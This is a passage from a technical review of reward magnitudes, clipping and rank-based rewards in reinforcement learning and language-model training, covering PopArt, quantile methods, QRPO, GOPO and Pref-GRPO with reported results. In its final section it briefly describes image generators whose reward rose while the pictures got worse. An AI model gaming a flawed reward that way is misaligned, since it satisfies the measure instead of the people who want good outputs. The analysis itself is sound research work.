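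The ratio in the last row does not depend on scale, and it is nearly the same for both models. By this rough measure, the graded model's worst errors, relative to its typical errors, are no milder than the other model's. A better test would divide each margin by the spread of the model's scores.

The units still matter for some purposes. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 3.83 predicts that 98% of people would prefer the higher-scoring answer, so the plain model was very confident about many pairs it got wrong. Smaller margins would also protect a developer who trains on raw scores with a fixed β. Smaller margins would not affect training on ranks, and rescaling the scores would not affect training with group normalisation.

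Stronger evidence that magnitudes carry information comes from predicting the labels. On 448 held-out pairs, the graded model predicted the exact label 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. Afsharrad and colleagues compared it with three reward models that used the same labels in simpler ways, and fitted boundaries to those models' scores afterwards to remove differences of scale. The best of the three predicted the exact label 16.1% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing among seven labels, and came within one level 48.7% of the time. How much a score gap reveals therefore depends heavily on how developers trained the reward model.

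Accuracy benchmarks detect the information in reward magnitudes poorly. When Afsharrad and colleagues randomly moved every training label up or down by one level, the average RewardBench score was 0.846, compared with 0.843 for the original labels. The benchmark tests only the direction of preferences, and the change left most directions the same.

Graded labels do not separate a very bad answer from a catastrophic one either, because the scale has a highest grade. An answer with a serious factual error and an answer that helps someone make a poison can both be labeled "significantly worse" than a good one.

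### Ordering harms by severity

Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, make a reward model account for the severity of violations without asking annotators to rate it. The reward model reads a safety policy along with the conversation and gives the final answer a score between 0 and 1. For each category of harm, such as violence, a language model lists more specific violations and sorts them by repeatedly picking the most severe one left. It then writes guidelines of increasing strictness, starting with one that forbids only the worst violation.

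Language models don't always write the guideline they were asked for, so Jiang and colleagues check the results with a safety classifier. They keep a pair of guidelines only if they can be 95% confident that the stricter one catches more than 95% of what the lenient one catches. Training then separates the same conversation's scores under the two guidelines by a margin. They inspected 100 of the retained pairs by hand, and 85 matched the intended order of strictness.

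The resulting scores contain information about harm that ordinary comparisons lack, and removing the severity pairs from training made the scores less well calibrated. However, the supervision still only provides an order, so the model can learn from it that one violation is worse than another, but not how much worse. The range from 0 to 1 further compresses differences at the extremes. If the model gives one answer a one-in-a-thousand probability of being safe and another a one-in-a-million probability, their rewards differ by less than 0.001, while their log-odds differ by 6.9. A developer who wanted to use the difference would do better to train on the log-odds.

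### Which errors hurt training

A reward model can misjudge an output without much harm to the language model trained on it. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyse this in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* for policy-gradient training of a simplified model. An output usually gains probability only if its score is above the current average, so an error that leaves a bad output below the average is mostly harmless. An error that lifts a bad output above the average is harmful, even if the best output still scores higher, because training may settle on the bad output for a long time.

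Some scoring errors help training. In one of their simulations, the best output has a true reward of 1, a mediocre output has 0.8 and all the others have −1. If the mediocre output starts out much more likely than the best one, training first concentrates on the mediocre output and then stalls. Giving the mediocre output a false score of −1 makes training concentrate directly on the best one.

Ranking could make such a stall worse. Suppose one reference answer in 1,000 is excellent, one in ten is mediocre and the rest are bad. If ties count as half-wins, the mediocre answers get a rank of about 0.95 and the excellent ones about 1, however large the real difference between them. Raw scores would preserve that difference and provide a stronger training signal for moving from mediocre answers to excellent ones.

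Shang and colleagues used this analysis to revise the usual measure of a reward model, ranking accuracy, which is the share of test cases in which the preferred answer scores highest. Their harm-aware accuracy does not count a mistake if all the worse answers still score below the language model's average for that prompt. They trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models and measured improvement with a separate reward model, which they treated as the ground truth. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so neither measure is reliable for choosing a reward model.

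The word "harmless" should be applied cautiously to catastrophic outputs, because success is measured by average true reward and every reward is between −1 and 1, so no output can be bad enough to dominate the average. Harm-aware accuracy also does not measure how far below average an output scores, and ranking discards the same information.

The same limit applies to a theorem about rare outputs. Shang and colleagues prove that if two reward functions differ only on outputs that are sufficiently improbable at the start, training on either leads to nearly the same policy. This holds even with exact gradients, where every possible output contributes to each update, so failing to sample rare outputs is not the only reason they have little influence. The condition on improbability is strict and becomes exponentially stricter as training goes on. "Nearly the same" refers to total variation distance,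 the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outputs. At a distance of 0.001, one policy could never produce a catastrophic answer while the other produced one in every thousand attempts.

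## Experiments with clipped and ranked rewards before language models

Researchers discarded reward magnitudes in video games and optimisation problems long before anyone trained a language model on ranks. The true score is available in these settings, so the experiments can show how learning without magnitudes changes an agent's behaviour.

### Clipping in Atari games

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that predicts from a game's screen how much reward each possible action will eventually bring. They wanted to use the same settings for seven games with very different scoring. Larger prediction errors cause larger updates, so a learning rate that suits a game scored in single points may be far too high for a game scored in thousands. So they changed every gain to +1 and every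 loss to −1 during training, and used the real scores only for testing.

DQN beat all earlier methods on six of the seven games and a human expert on three. But Mnih and colleagues warned that clipping could hurt performance, because the agent receives the same reward for a large gain as for a small one. Clipping preserves the difference between a gain and a loss, which ranking discards. However, the agent maximises the number of gains minus the number of losses. If it gains 1 point twice and loses 1,000 once, its clipped total is +1, while its true total is −998.

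### Restoring the magnitudes

Three years later, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, replaced clipping with a method called PopArt. It keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the values that the network is learning to predict, and trains the network on the normalised values. When μ and σ change, PopArt also adjusts the weights $w$ and bias $b$ of the network's last layer:

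$$w_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}\, w, \qquad b_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sigma b + \mu - \mu_{\text{new}}}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}$$

With this adjustment, the network's predictions in real points stay the same.

PopArt resembles GRPO's group normalisation and also limits the size of normalised values. If each new value has weight $\eta$ in the running averages, no normalised value can exceed $\sqrt{(1-\eta)/\eta}$ in size, which equals GRPO's limit of $\sqrt{G-1}$ when $\eta = 1/G$. But PopArt uses one running mean and standard deviation for a whole game, while GRPO calculates new ones for every prompt. PopArt therefore preserves differences in stakes between situations within a game.

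Van Hasselt and colleagues compared three versions of Double DQN, an improved DQN, on 57 games: one with clipped rewards, one with unclipped rewards, and one that used PopArt instead of clipping. Without clipping or PopArt, the typical size of an update varied between games by a factor of more than a million, so no single learning rate could suit them all. PopArt reduced this to less than a factor of 100. The table gives average scores for some of the games that changed most, and for two where the agents pursued different goals.

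| Game | Clipped rewards | PopArt | Human tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centipede | 5,409 | 49,066 | 12,017 |
| Gopher | 14,841 | 56,218 | 2,413 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,711 | 4,964 | 6,952 |
| Time Pilot | 8,339 | 4,870 | 5,229 |
| Video Pinball | 309,942 | 56,287 | 17,668 |
| Star Gunner | 60,142 | 589 | 10,250 |

In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can earn 1,600 points, far more than eating a pellet. The agent trained on clipped rewards treated the two alike, while the PopArt agent learned to hunt ghosts.

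In Time Pilot, the PopArt agent learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earns many points and leads to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, which was safer and earned more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to both agents giving little weight to rewards more than a dozen or so seconds away. The PopArt agent learned from the correct reward magnitudes, but these led it to pursue large immediate rewards and lose later ones.

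PopArt did at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games. On a scale from 0% for random play to 100% for the human tester, the difference in PopArt's favour had a median of 0.4 percentage points and a mean of 34. Restoring magnitudes greatly changed the scores on individual games but barely changed the typical result. A possible reason, noted in *Return-based Scaling* (2021), is that collecting many rewards regardless of their size happens to suit the design of many Atari games. A setting in which one loss can outweigh thousands of gains would be a harder test for clipping.

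A smaller experiment in the PopArt paper comes closer to that setting. A network learned to convert binary numbers to decimal values between 0 and 1,023, but the answer to every thousandth example was 65,535. Ordinary training needed a low learning rate to remain stable when this value appeared, and it barely improved in between. PopArt could use a learning rate ten times as high and had much smaller errors by the end. Large, rare values therefore don't necessarily stop a network from learning ordinary ones. However, the large value always came with the same input, so the network could learn to predict it.

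*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) later extended PopArt to a single agent that plays all 57 games. The agent reached a median of 110% of human performance with clipped rewards and 101% with unclipped rewards. Without PopArt, the same agent reached about 60% with clipped rewards and close to 0% with unclipped rewards. PopArt helped even when rewards were clipped, because the total reward an agent can collect still differs between games.

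Clipping remains in use despite these alternatives. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) points out that clipping makes a reward of 1 indistinguishable from a reward of 1,000. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) still clips rewards in its Atari training but reports the unclipped scores.

### Ranks in evolution strategies

Evolution strategies train a network by repeatedly testing small changes to its parameters. At each step, the algorithm makes many slightly altered copies of the parameters, measures how well each copy performs (its fitness), and moves the parameters towards the better copies.

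*Efficient Natural Evolution Strategies* (2012) explains why raw fitness causes trouble. When fitness varies wildly, a few extreme values dominate the update, which can make the search settle too early or become numerically unstable. The usual remedy is to replace fitness with a function of rank. Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues (2011), in *Natural Evolution Strategies*, give the copy in place $k$ out of $\lambda$ the weight

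$$u_k = \frac{\max\left(0,\ \ln(\lambda/2 + 1) - \ln k\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{\lambda} \max\left(0,\ \ln(\lambda/2 + 1) - \ln j\right)} - \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

For eight copies, the weights from best to worst are about +0.37, +0.16, +0.03 and −0.06, then −0.125 for each of the last four. *Non-Differentiable Supervised Learning with Evolution Strategies and Hybrid Methods* (2019) notes that the whole lower half gets the same weight. The formula therefore discards even the order of the copies in that half, and a disastrous copy counts the same as one just below the middle. Wierstra and colleagues found that the exact formula mattered little as long as it used ranks and gave better copies higher weights.

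Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used ranks to train game-playing and walking agents. They did this to remove the influence of outliers and to make the search less likely to get stuck early in a poor solution. With about the same amount of computation, their Atari agents beat those of a standard policy-gradient method on 23 games and did worse on 28. The comparison tests the whole method, so it cannot isolate the effect of ranking.

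These methods rank sets of parameters, whereas the language-model methods rank single outputs, and the difference can matter when failures are rare. In the earlier example of two policies, B usually scores slightly better than A but occasionally fails disastrously. B nearly always wins if a developer ranks single attempts, but it loses if the developer averages each policy's raw scores over thousands of attempts before ranking them. Averaging first lets the severity of a failure affect which policy wins, although the ranks still don't show the margin. It only helps if there are enough attempts for the failure to show up in the average.

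Ranking remains standard in this field. *Natural Variational Annealing for Multimodal Optimization* (2025) transforms fitness according to its quantile in the current search distribution, and *Bridging Spherical Black-Box Optimizers* (2026) calls rank-based weights a common choice. The 2026 paper also describes an alternative, normalising fitness by its mean and standard deviation, as GRPO does with rewards.

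### Competing against recent results

In games such as chess, an agent can train against itself, so its opponent is always as strong as it is. In *Ranked Reward*, Laterre, Cohen and colleagues (2018) wanted the same benefit for problems without an opponent. They trained an agent to pack boxes into the smallest possible bin, and scored a perfect packing 1 and wasteful ones lower.

Their method stores the agent's last 250 scores and finds a chosen percentile of them, such as the 75th. If $r$ is the new score and $r_\alpha$ the score at that percentile, the agent receives

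$$z = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } r > r_\alpha \text{ or } r = 1 \\ -1 & \text{if } r < r_\alpha \\ \pm 1 \text{ at random} & \text{if } r = r_\alpha < 1 \end{cases}$$

The threshold rises as the agent improves, which avoids the saturation that a fixed set of references causes. Choosing the reward at random for ties prevents the agent from earning a steady +1 by staying at its current level.

The method can also enlarge small differences between very good results. In the two-dimensional problem, a perfect packing scored 1 and the next best scored 0.96, and an agent trained on the raw scores did not learn a clear preference for perfect packings. With the 75th percentile as the threshold, once more than a quarter of recent packings were perfect, a score of 1 earned +1 and a score of 0.96 earned −1. The agent then came to produce mostly perfect packings. A threshold at the median rewarded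 too many imperfect packings, and one at the 90th percentile initially gave the agent too few successes to learn from.

The benefit on new problems was less consistent. The table gives average scores for the trained networks without the search that normally helps them choose moves.

| Test problem | Raw scores | Median threshold | 75th-percentile threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, 10 boxes | 0.938 | 0.953 | 0.926 |
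| 2D, 50 boxes | 0.960 | 0.960 | 0.952 |
| 3D, 10 boxes | 0.807 | 0.902 | 0.903 |
| 3D, 50 boxes | 0.762 | 0.838 | 0.816 |

Ranking clearly helped in three dimensions but hardly helped in two, where the 75th-percentile threshold did slightly worse than raw scores. The experiment did not test stretching the gaps between raw scores while keeping their relative sizes, so the gain in three dimensions may not require ranking.

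Another limitation is that the stored scores come from different packing problems, so an agent may fall below the threshold only because its latest problem was hard. Laterre and colleagues tried having the agent solve the same problem several times, but this made no difference because their problems were about equally difficult. Later methods for language models make this kind of comparison during training by ranking only answers to the same prompt.

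### When a death has no natural number

In some settings, numerical rewards are questionable even before they are clipped or ranked. *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019), a survey, describes work on cancer treatment in which an agent received −60 for a patient's death and +15 for a cure. The survey calls such numbers somewhat arbitrary and says it is unclear how changing them would affect the treatments the agent learns.

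Based on the two numbers alone, four cures make up for one death. If the penalty were −600, it would take forty. Doctors can agree that a cure is better than continued illness, and that continued illness is better than death, without a basis for choosing between four and forty. An agent that learns only from the order of these outcomes cannot learn an arbitrary ratio between them. This is the best argument for using order alone, and it applies most strongly to catastrophic outcomes, whose penalties are the hardest to justify.

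The difficulty is that treatments carry risks, and an order of outcomes does not determine which risks are acceptable. Weng had studied decision problems with ordered rewards, including preferences defined by a reference point, which resemble ranking against reference samples. Gilbert and Weng (2016), in *Quantile Reinforcement Learning*, then proposed an algorithm that judges a policy by a quantile of its outcomes. For a chosen level $\tau$, one version of the criterion is the lowest outcome $g$ for which

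$$\Pr(\text{outcome is } g \text{ or worse}) \ge \tau$$

Suppose one treatment cures 91% of patients and kills 9%, while another cures 45%, leaves 55% ill and kills nobody. At $\tau = 0.5$, the first treatment is rated "cured" and the second "ill", so the first wins. At $\tau = 0.05$, the first is rated "dead" and the second "ill", so the second wins. The trade-off now depends on $\tau$ instead of the penalty of −60. The choice of $\tau$ may be easier to justify, because it refers to a probability rather than a value placed on a life.

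But the criterion is unaffected by any catastrophe with probability below $\tau$. At $\tau = 0.05$, a treatment that kills 4% of patients and cures the rest gets the same rating as one that cures everybody. The average rank would at least fall as deaths became more common. A developer could set $\tau$ to one in 10,000, but would then need many more samples to estimate the quantile.

Quantiles are also awkward to optimise because, as Gilbert and Weng point out, a plan that is best at the start may no longer be best halfway through. Their algorithm follows the original plan throughout. They tested it on a simple model of the quiz show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?*

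Jiang, Hu and Peng (2022), in *Quantile-Based Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to neural networks. Their algorithm tracks a quantile of the agent's current results and assigns −1 to every result at or below it and 0 to the rest. Apart from a constant and a factor of two, this is the same signal as in *Ranked Reward*, but a low quantile makes training concentrate on avoiding poor results. They cite catastrophes such as the 2008 financial crisis as motivation. However, a ruinous loss gets the same −1 as one just below the threshold, so the method controls how often bad results occur but not how bad they are.

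*Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adapted Q-learning and deep Q-networks to use only the order of rewards. The adapted versions performed about as well as the numerical ones on several standard test problems, so the order of rewards can be enough to learn ordinary tasks.

### Squashing without erasing

A developer can also compress large numbers in a way that another formula can reverse. DreamerV3, a game-playing agent from 2023, popularised the function

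$$\mathrm{symlog}(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x| + 1)$$

The inverse of symlog is $\mathrm{sign}(x)\,(e^{|x|} - 1)$. The highest possible scores in Atari games range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball, according to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023). Symlog turns these into about 2.4 and 18.3. Clipping would turn a single reward of either size into 1.

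A similar technique, squashing, had already overtaken PopArt. The network in *Observe and Look Further* (2018) predicts squashed values, and the agent did significantly worse when PopArt replaced squashing. The paper suggests this was because the agent met very large rewards at the start of training, before PopArt's running averages could adjust. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that squashing then became the dominant way to handle unclipped Atari rewards, and that Agent57, a leading Atari agent, used it.

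A reversible squashing function such as symlog preserves the size of each score, but averaging the squashed scores before converting back can nearly erase the effect of a rare, very low score. If an output scores −1,000,000 once in 10,000 attempts and 0 otherwise, its true average is −100. Symlog turns the −1,000,000 into about −13.8, so the squashed scores average about −0.0014, and converting that average back still gives about −0.0014.

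A network can avoid this error by predicting the probability of each range of squashed scores. The developer then converts those ranges back into points before averaging, which recovers the −100 if the predicted probabilities are right. The network still needs enough examples of the failure to learn its one-in-10,000 probability. Using symlog scores directly as rewards would not solve the problem, because training would maximise their average and treat the million-point loss as a loss of 13.8.

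## Experiments that rank language-model outputs

Summaries and chat replies have no real score to check against, as Atari games do, so most experiments with ranked rewards ask another model which answers are better. By that measure, training on ranks usually does as well as the alternatives or a few percentage points better. Many of the experiments also changed something besides the reward, such as the size of the updates or the model that judges the outputs, so ranking may explain only part of any improvement.

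### Training towards a known probability

The quantile-reward method of Matrenok and colleagues, QRPO, starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the change in probability that each output $y$ should undergo:

$$\beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = F(r(x,y)) - \beta \ln Z$$

With ranks, $Z$ depends only on β, so a developer who has estimated an output's rank knows the whole right-hand side. QRPO trains the model to match it by minimising the squared error

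$$\left( F(r(x,y)) - \beta \ln Z - \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right)^2$$

averaged over a dataset of prompts and answers. The answers can come from an existing dataset or a stronger model, whereas PPO and GRPO need fresh samples from the model in training.

At β = 0.1, the term β ln Z is about 0.77. In one of the datasets that Matrenok and colleagues used, the better answer in each pair had an average rank of about 0.91 and the worse one about 0.45. So an answer at rank 0.91 should become about four times as likely, and one at 0.45 about 1/24 as likely. Training changed the probabilities in those directions, although the better answers became somewhat less likely at first. Methods that learn only from the difference between two answers often make both less likely.

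With a weaker penalty, QRPO mostly pushes answers down. At β = 0.003, the error at the start of training is 0.017 for an answer at rank 1 and −0.983 for an answer at rank 0. Each update is proportional to the error, so QRPO initially pushes the rank 0 answer down about 56 times as hard as it pushes the rank 1 answer up.

### How many references QRPO needs

Matrenok and colleagues used one reference sample per prompt for Magpie-Air, a chat dataset whose answers come from a stronger model than the ones they trained. They used three for UltraFeedback, a chat dataset with weaker answers, and 20 for LeetCode, a set of programming problems. The reward in the Magpie-Air runs therefore indicated only whether an answer scored at least as well as one sample from the reference policy.

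One experiment varied the number of references used to train a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on Magpie-Air prompts. One or three references gave nearly the best result when the training answers came from the stronger model, but results improved steadily with more references when the answers came from the reference policy itself.

The difference comes from where the training answers fall in the reference distribution. An answer of median quality should lose probability at β = 0.1. With one reference, it wins half of the time, and QRPO then makes it more likely. With 20 references, it would have to match or beat at least 16 of them to gain probability, which happens about 0.6% of the time. An answer from a stronger model might beat 98% of reference answers, so it would win a single comparison 98% of the time, and adding 19 references would correct few errors.

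The better source of answers depended on the penalty β. At β = 0.1, the model's own samples gave better results than the stronger model's answers, even with fairly few references. At β = 0.003, the stronger model's answers gave the best results of all, and the model's own samples came close only when many were used as references.

### QRPO against methods that learn from pairs

The main comparison was with three methods that learn from pairs of answers. DPO uses only which answer is better. SimPO is a variant of DPO that adjusts for answer length. REBEL also uses how much better the answer is, by training the model so that the difference between the two answers' changes in log-probability matches the difference between their scores.

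Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models for each method. For chat, they tried three learning rates and three values of β on each of six kinds of training data, with two starting models and two datasets, which makes 216 models. The other nine were for programming. The six kinds of data differed in whether the model first imitated the dataset's preferred answers, and in whether the training pairs came from the dataset or from the model's own samples. The researchers used a validation set to choose which model represented each method.

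The table gives the results of the selected models. The chat figures are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers, corrected for the judge's preference for long answers. The LeetCode figure is the average share of test cases that a program passes.

| Test | QRPO | DPO | SimPO | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 50.6% | 47.7% | 49.2% | 46.3% |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 49.8% | 39.4% | 47.0% | 39.5% |
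| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 44.4% | 42.1% | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8% | 38.8% | 38.8% | 31.5% |
| Llama 8B, LeetCode | 32.7% | 30.2% | 22.3% | 26.1% |

QRPO had the best chat results with Llama, but its results with Mistral were mixed. It tied with DPO and SimPO on UltraFeedback. On Magpie-Air it had a small lead with the length correction, but without the correction it won 46.6% of comparisons, while DPO and SimPO each won about 50%.

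On LeetCode, the starting model passed 20.9% of the tests. QRPO beat DPO by 2.5 points, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.4 points across three seeds, so the lead is probably real but not large. Unlike the other losses, the QRPO loss also used the scores of 20 reference programs per problem. Because ties count as full wins, a program that fails every test gets a rank of 1 if all 20 reference programs also fail every test, and QRPO then raises that program's probability.

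REBEL's results are the most relevant to whether score magnitudes help. REBEL uses the gap between two scores, which DPO discards, yet DPO did better in four of the five rows and practically tied in the other. But the search for good settings may have put REBEL at a disadvantage. The β values tried for REBEL were 100 times apart, while those for DPO and QRPO were about three times apart, so REBEL's best setting could easily have fallen between two values. Ranks avoid this problem because the right β doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.

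Matrenok and colleagues also found that QRPO and REBEL were less biased towards long answers than DPO and SimPO. All four learned from the same reward model, whose developers had trained it to resist that bias. Matrenok and colleagues conjecture that QRPO and REBEL benefit from this training because they use the scores directly, and that turning scores into preferences loses the benefit. But the comparison used Llama models trained on Magpie-Air, where QRPO had one reference answer per prompt, so its reward was as coarse as a preference. QRPO's lower bias more likely comes from comparing each answer with a sample from the reference policy instead of the other answer in the pair, or from how its loss behaves.

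### Ranking outputs against their own group

Choi and colleagues tested ranking outputs within each training group. Their method, GOPO, replaces the normalised scores in GRPO with evenly spaced advantages from +2 to −2. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters with both methods, using eight outputs per prompt. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, chatting and following instructions.

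For summaries and chat, GPT-5 compared answers from the two versions after the same number of training steps. It chose a winner on each of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the answer that won most of these criteria won the comparison. The table gives GOPO's win rate over GRPO, averaged over all checkpoints and three sampling temperatures, with the range in brackets.

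| Model | Summaries | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 0.55 (0.51–0.62) | 0.51 (0.47–0.57) |
| 4B | 0.53 (0.46–0.60) | 0.53 (0.47–0.60) |
| 8B | 0.57 (0.52–0.61) | 0.53 (0.46–0.59) |

GOPO's advantage is fairly consistent for summaries and slight for chat. With the 8B model, it won every comparison on summaries but lost five of 24 on chat.

One pair of summaries illustrates the kind of difference a judge might notice. A poster who suffered headaches on a diet had written that caffeine withdrawal couldn't be the cause, because they still drank coffee. Halfway through training, the GRPO model wrote that the poster avoided caffeine, while the GOPO model wrote that the poster had ruled caffeine out as a cause. (Choi and colleagues chose this example to show GOPO at its best.)

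For instruction following, a program checked whether answers obeyed rules such as a ban on commas. The 1.7B model also reached higher scores at earlier checkpoints with GOPO on this task.

### Faster learning or larger steps

GOPO reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half the steps, for example at step 100 of 200 for the 8B model on summaries and at step 250 of 500 for the 1.7B model. With GPT-5 as the judge, these earlier GOPO models had win rates of 0.50 to 0.53 against the final GRPO models.

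GOPO's advantages are also larger than GRPO's. With groups of eight, this raises the mean squared noise in its updates to 1.71 times GRPO's. Choi and colleagues report using the same learning rate for all runs, and no run compensates for the difference.

How much this matters depends on the optimiser. With plain gradient steps, larger advantages move the model further at every step. Adam cancels any constant factor in the gradient, so a uniform increase in the advantages would not lengthen its steps. It would still make the KL penalty relatively weaker, because the penalty does not grow with the advantages. Consistent with this, Choi and colleagues found that the KL divergence from the reference policy rose faster with GOPO.

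They also used KL divergence to decide when to stop training the larger models, ending it once the GOPO model's divergence from the reference policy reached a set value. A GRPO model stopped at the same step would usually have diverged less, and might have improved further if trained to the same divergence.

The 4B model's results on summaries are consistent with GOPO only learning faster than GRPO. GOPO's average win rate fell from 0.57 over the first three checkpoints to 0.50 over the last three, as if GRPO had caught up. With the 1.7B and 8B models, GOPO's win rate was still about 0.56 at the last checkpoint, so speed may not explain its whole lead. To settle the question, a developer could scale GOPO's advantages down to the same average size as GRPO's, or compare the two methods at equal KL divergence.

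### Ranks and normalised scores at equal KL divergence

Balashankar and colleagues compared ranking with GRPO at equal KL divergence, but they ranked outputs against 100 fixed reference answers per prompt. They used PPO to train PaLM-2 S, a Google language model, on these ranks, and varied β to measure the win rate at different KL divergences from the starting model. The trade-off between win rate and KL divergence was about the same as GRPO's. Since GRPO keeps the relative gaps between scores, this suggests that those gaps had little effect on the win rate. The practical benefit was that the 100 reference answers could be generated before training, whereas GRPO needs several new answers to each prompt at every step.

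On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, plain ranks also gave a better trade-off than other methods that aim for a high win rate, including BOND and IPO. On Reddit summaries, the trade-off was similar. A larger PaLM-2 model judged the outputs, and its judgments matched human preferences about 77% of the time.

Win rate is a favourable test for training on ranks, because such training maximises win rate. Using a separate judge protects against some errors in the reward model, but win rate still counts a narrow loss the same as a disastrous one.

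### Reshaping ranks for repeated sampling

Balashankar and colleagues also reshaped ranks for people who draw several answers and keep the best, and for attackers who draw several and use the worst. A simple function of the rank $u$ that works well for both is

$$\Phi_t(u) = \mathrm{sign}(t)\, e^{tu}$$

A positive $t$ stretches the top of the scale, so training focuses on improving the best answers, while a negative $t$ stretches the bottom, so training focuses on avoiding the worst.

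The optimal policy formula shows how strong the effect is. The table compares the plain rank with $t = -10$, both at β = 0.1.

| Rank of the output | Optimum for the plain rank | Optimum for $t = -10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,200 times less likely | 15,700 times less likely |
| 0.05 | 1,340 times less likely | 310 times less likely |
| 0.5 | 15 times less likely | 1.3 times as likely |
| 1 | 10 times as likely | 1.4 times as likely |

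The reshaped rank makes the worst output about 50 times rarer relative to an output at rank 0.05, while the plain rank makes it 1.6 times rarer. The drawback of the reshaped rank is that the best outputs hardly gain any probability.

A reward with $t = 10$ raised the win rate for the best of four answers by up to 3% on helpfulness and up to 8% on summaries, compared with the best competing method. A reward with $t = -10$ gave an improvement of up to 5% for the worst of four answers on harmlessness. Calculations with a simple artificial model had favoured the same values, so a developer can choose the function before training. The choice was not very sensitive to the number of answers drawn, and functions designed for the best of two or four answers also beat the competing methods for the best of 32.

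Reshaping the ranks can therefore greatly change how training treats bad answers, but the worst answer still gets the same value whether it is clumsy or dangerous.

### Ranks as tie-breakers

In mathematics, where a checker marks each answer right or wrong, ranks can separate answers that would otherwise tie. In *From Absolute to Relative*, Niu, He and colleagues (2026) observed that late in GRPO training, fewer than 40% of groups contained both right and wrong answers, and the other groups contributed nothing to learning.

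Their remedy is to order the answers in each group and add a small bonus to the correctness score $s$:

$$s + 0.1 \tanh\left(\frac{k_{\max}}{k} - 1\right)$$

where $k$ is the answer's place and $k_{\max}$ is the last place. In a group of eight, the bonus is 0.100 for first place, 0.0995 for second, 0.076 for fourth and zero for eighth. It barely distinguishes the best two answers and makes its largest steps in the middle of the group.

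The ranking always puts correct answers before wrong ones and shorter correct answers before much longer ones, and a reward model orders the rest. Ranks are convenient here because the developer doesn't have to decide how many points of quality a shorter answer is worth. Another rule stops the advantage of a correct answer from falling below −0.001. Without it, training could discourage a correct answer merely for coming last among eight correct ones.

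With an 8-billion-parameter model, the ranking method averaged 65.9 on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 62.9 for GRPO, and 64.8 on logic puzzles, compared with 54.3. But the ranking method also added information. It used a reward model that had learned to order answers, while the correctness check alone can't rank one correct answer above another. The gains therefore don't show that discarding magnitudes helps.

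A writing experiment came closer to isolating the effect of ranks. Niu and colleagues used GRPO to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on scores from each of two existing reward models. They repeated the training with each answer's score replaced by its rank within the group, with ranks spaced evenly from 0 to 1. On WritingBench, where another language model grades the texts, using ranks raised the overall score from 72.9 to 73.6 with one reward model and from 73.1 to 74.7 with the other. They reported no error bars, so the smaller gain could be chance.

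Replacing the reward model made a much larger difference. Niu and colleagues trained a model that reads four answers together and ranks them instead of scoring each one alone. With this model, the score rose to 81.3, 6.6 points above the best result from ranking existing scores. In this experiment, the quality of the ranking mattered far more than discarding the gaps between scores.

### When small gaps become large advantages

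Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, describe training runs for image generators in which the reward kept rising while the pictures got worse. One reward model led the generator towards unnaturally dark images and another towards oversaturated colours. The researchers attribute this to the way GRPO normalises scores, a problem they call illusory advantage. Images made from the same prompt often look alike and get nearly the same score, and GRPO magnifies the small differences by dividing them by a tiny standard deviation.

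If eight images score 0.700, 0.701 and so on up to 0.707, GRPO gives them evenly spaced advantages from −1.53 to +1.53, the same as it would give images that scored 1, 2 and so on up to 8. If the reward model gives dark images slightly higher scores, that bias can determine the whole update when the images are otherwise equally good.

Pref-GRPO replaces the scores with comparisons. A second type of reward model looks at two images side by side and picks the better one. Each image's reward is the share of the other images in its group that it beats:

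$$w_i = \frac{\text{number of other images that image } i \text{ beats}}{G-1}$$

The method then normalises these win rates in the usual way. Wang and colleagues argue that comparisons are more reliable than scores when images are close in quality. They add that win rates spread out between 0 and 1, so the normalisation avoids dividing by a tiny number.

The second argument is weaker than it seems because win rates can produce the same advantages as the nearly identical scores did. If the judge ranks eight images consistently, their win rates run from 0 to 1 in equal steps, and normalising them gives advantages from −1.53 to +1.53.

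Pref-GRPO can also amplify noise. If the judge picked every winner by tossing a coin, the win rates would have a standard deviation of about 0.19, compared with 0.33 for a consistent order. Dividing by the standard deviation would make the coin tosses count as much as a perfect ranking. The method therefore helps only to the extent that its judge is right more often than the scores are.

Wang and colleagues report that Pref-GRPO reduced the visible damage to images and improved the overall result on their own benchmark by 5.84%. The largest gains, about 12% each, were in rendering text and in prompts that require logical reasoning. Because the method changes the judge as well as the reward, we can't tell from these results how much of the improvement came from discarding magnitudes. A useful control would rank the images by the original reward model's scores. If the dark images returned,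 most of the improvement would be due to the change of judge.
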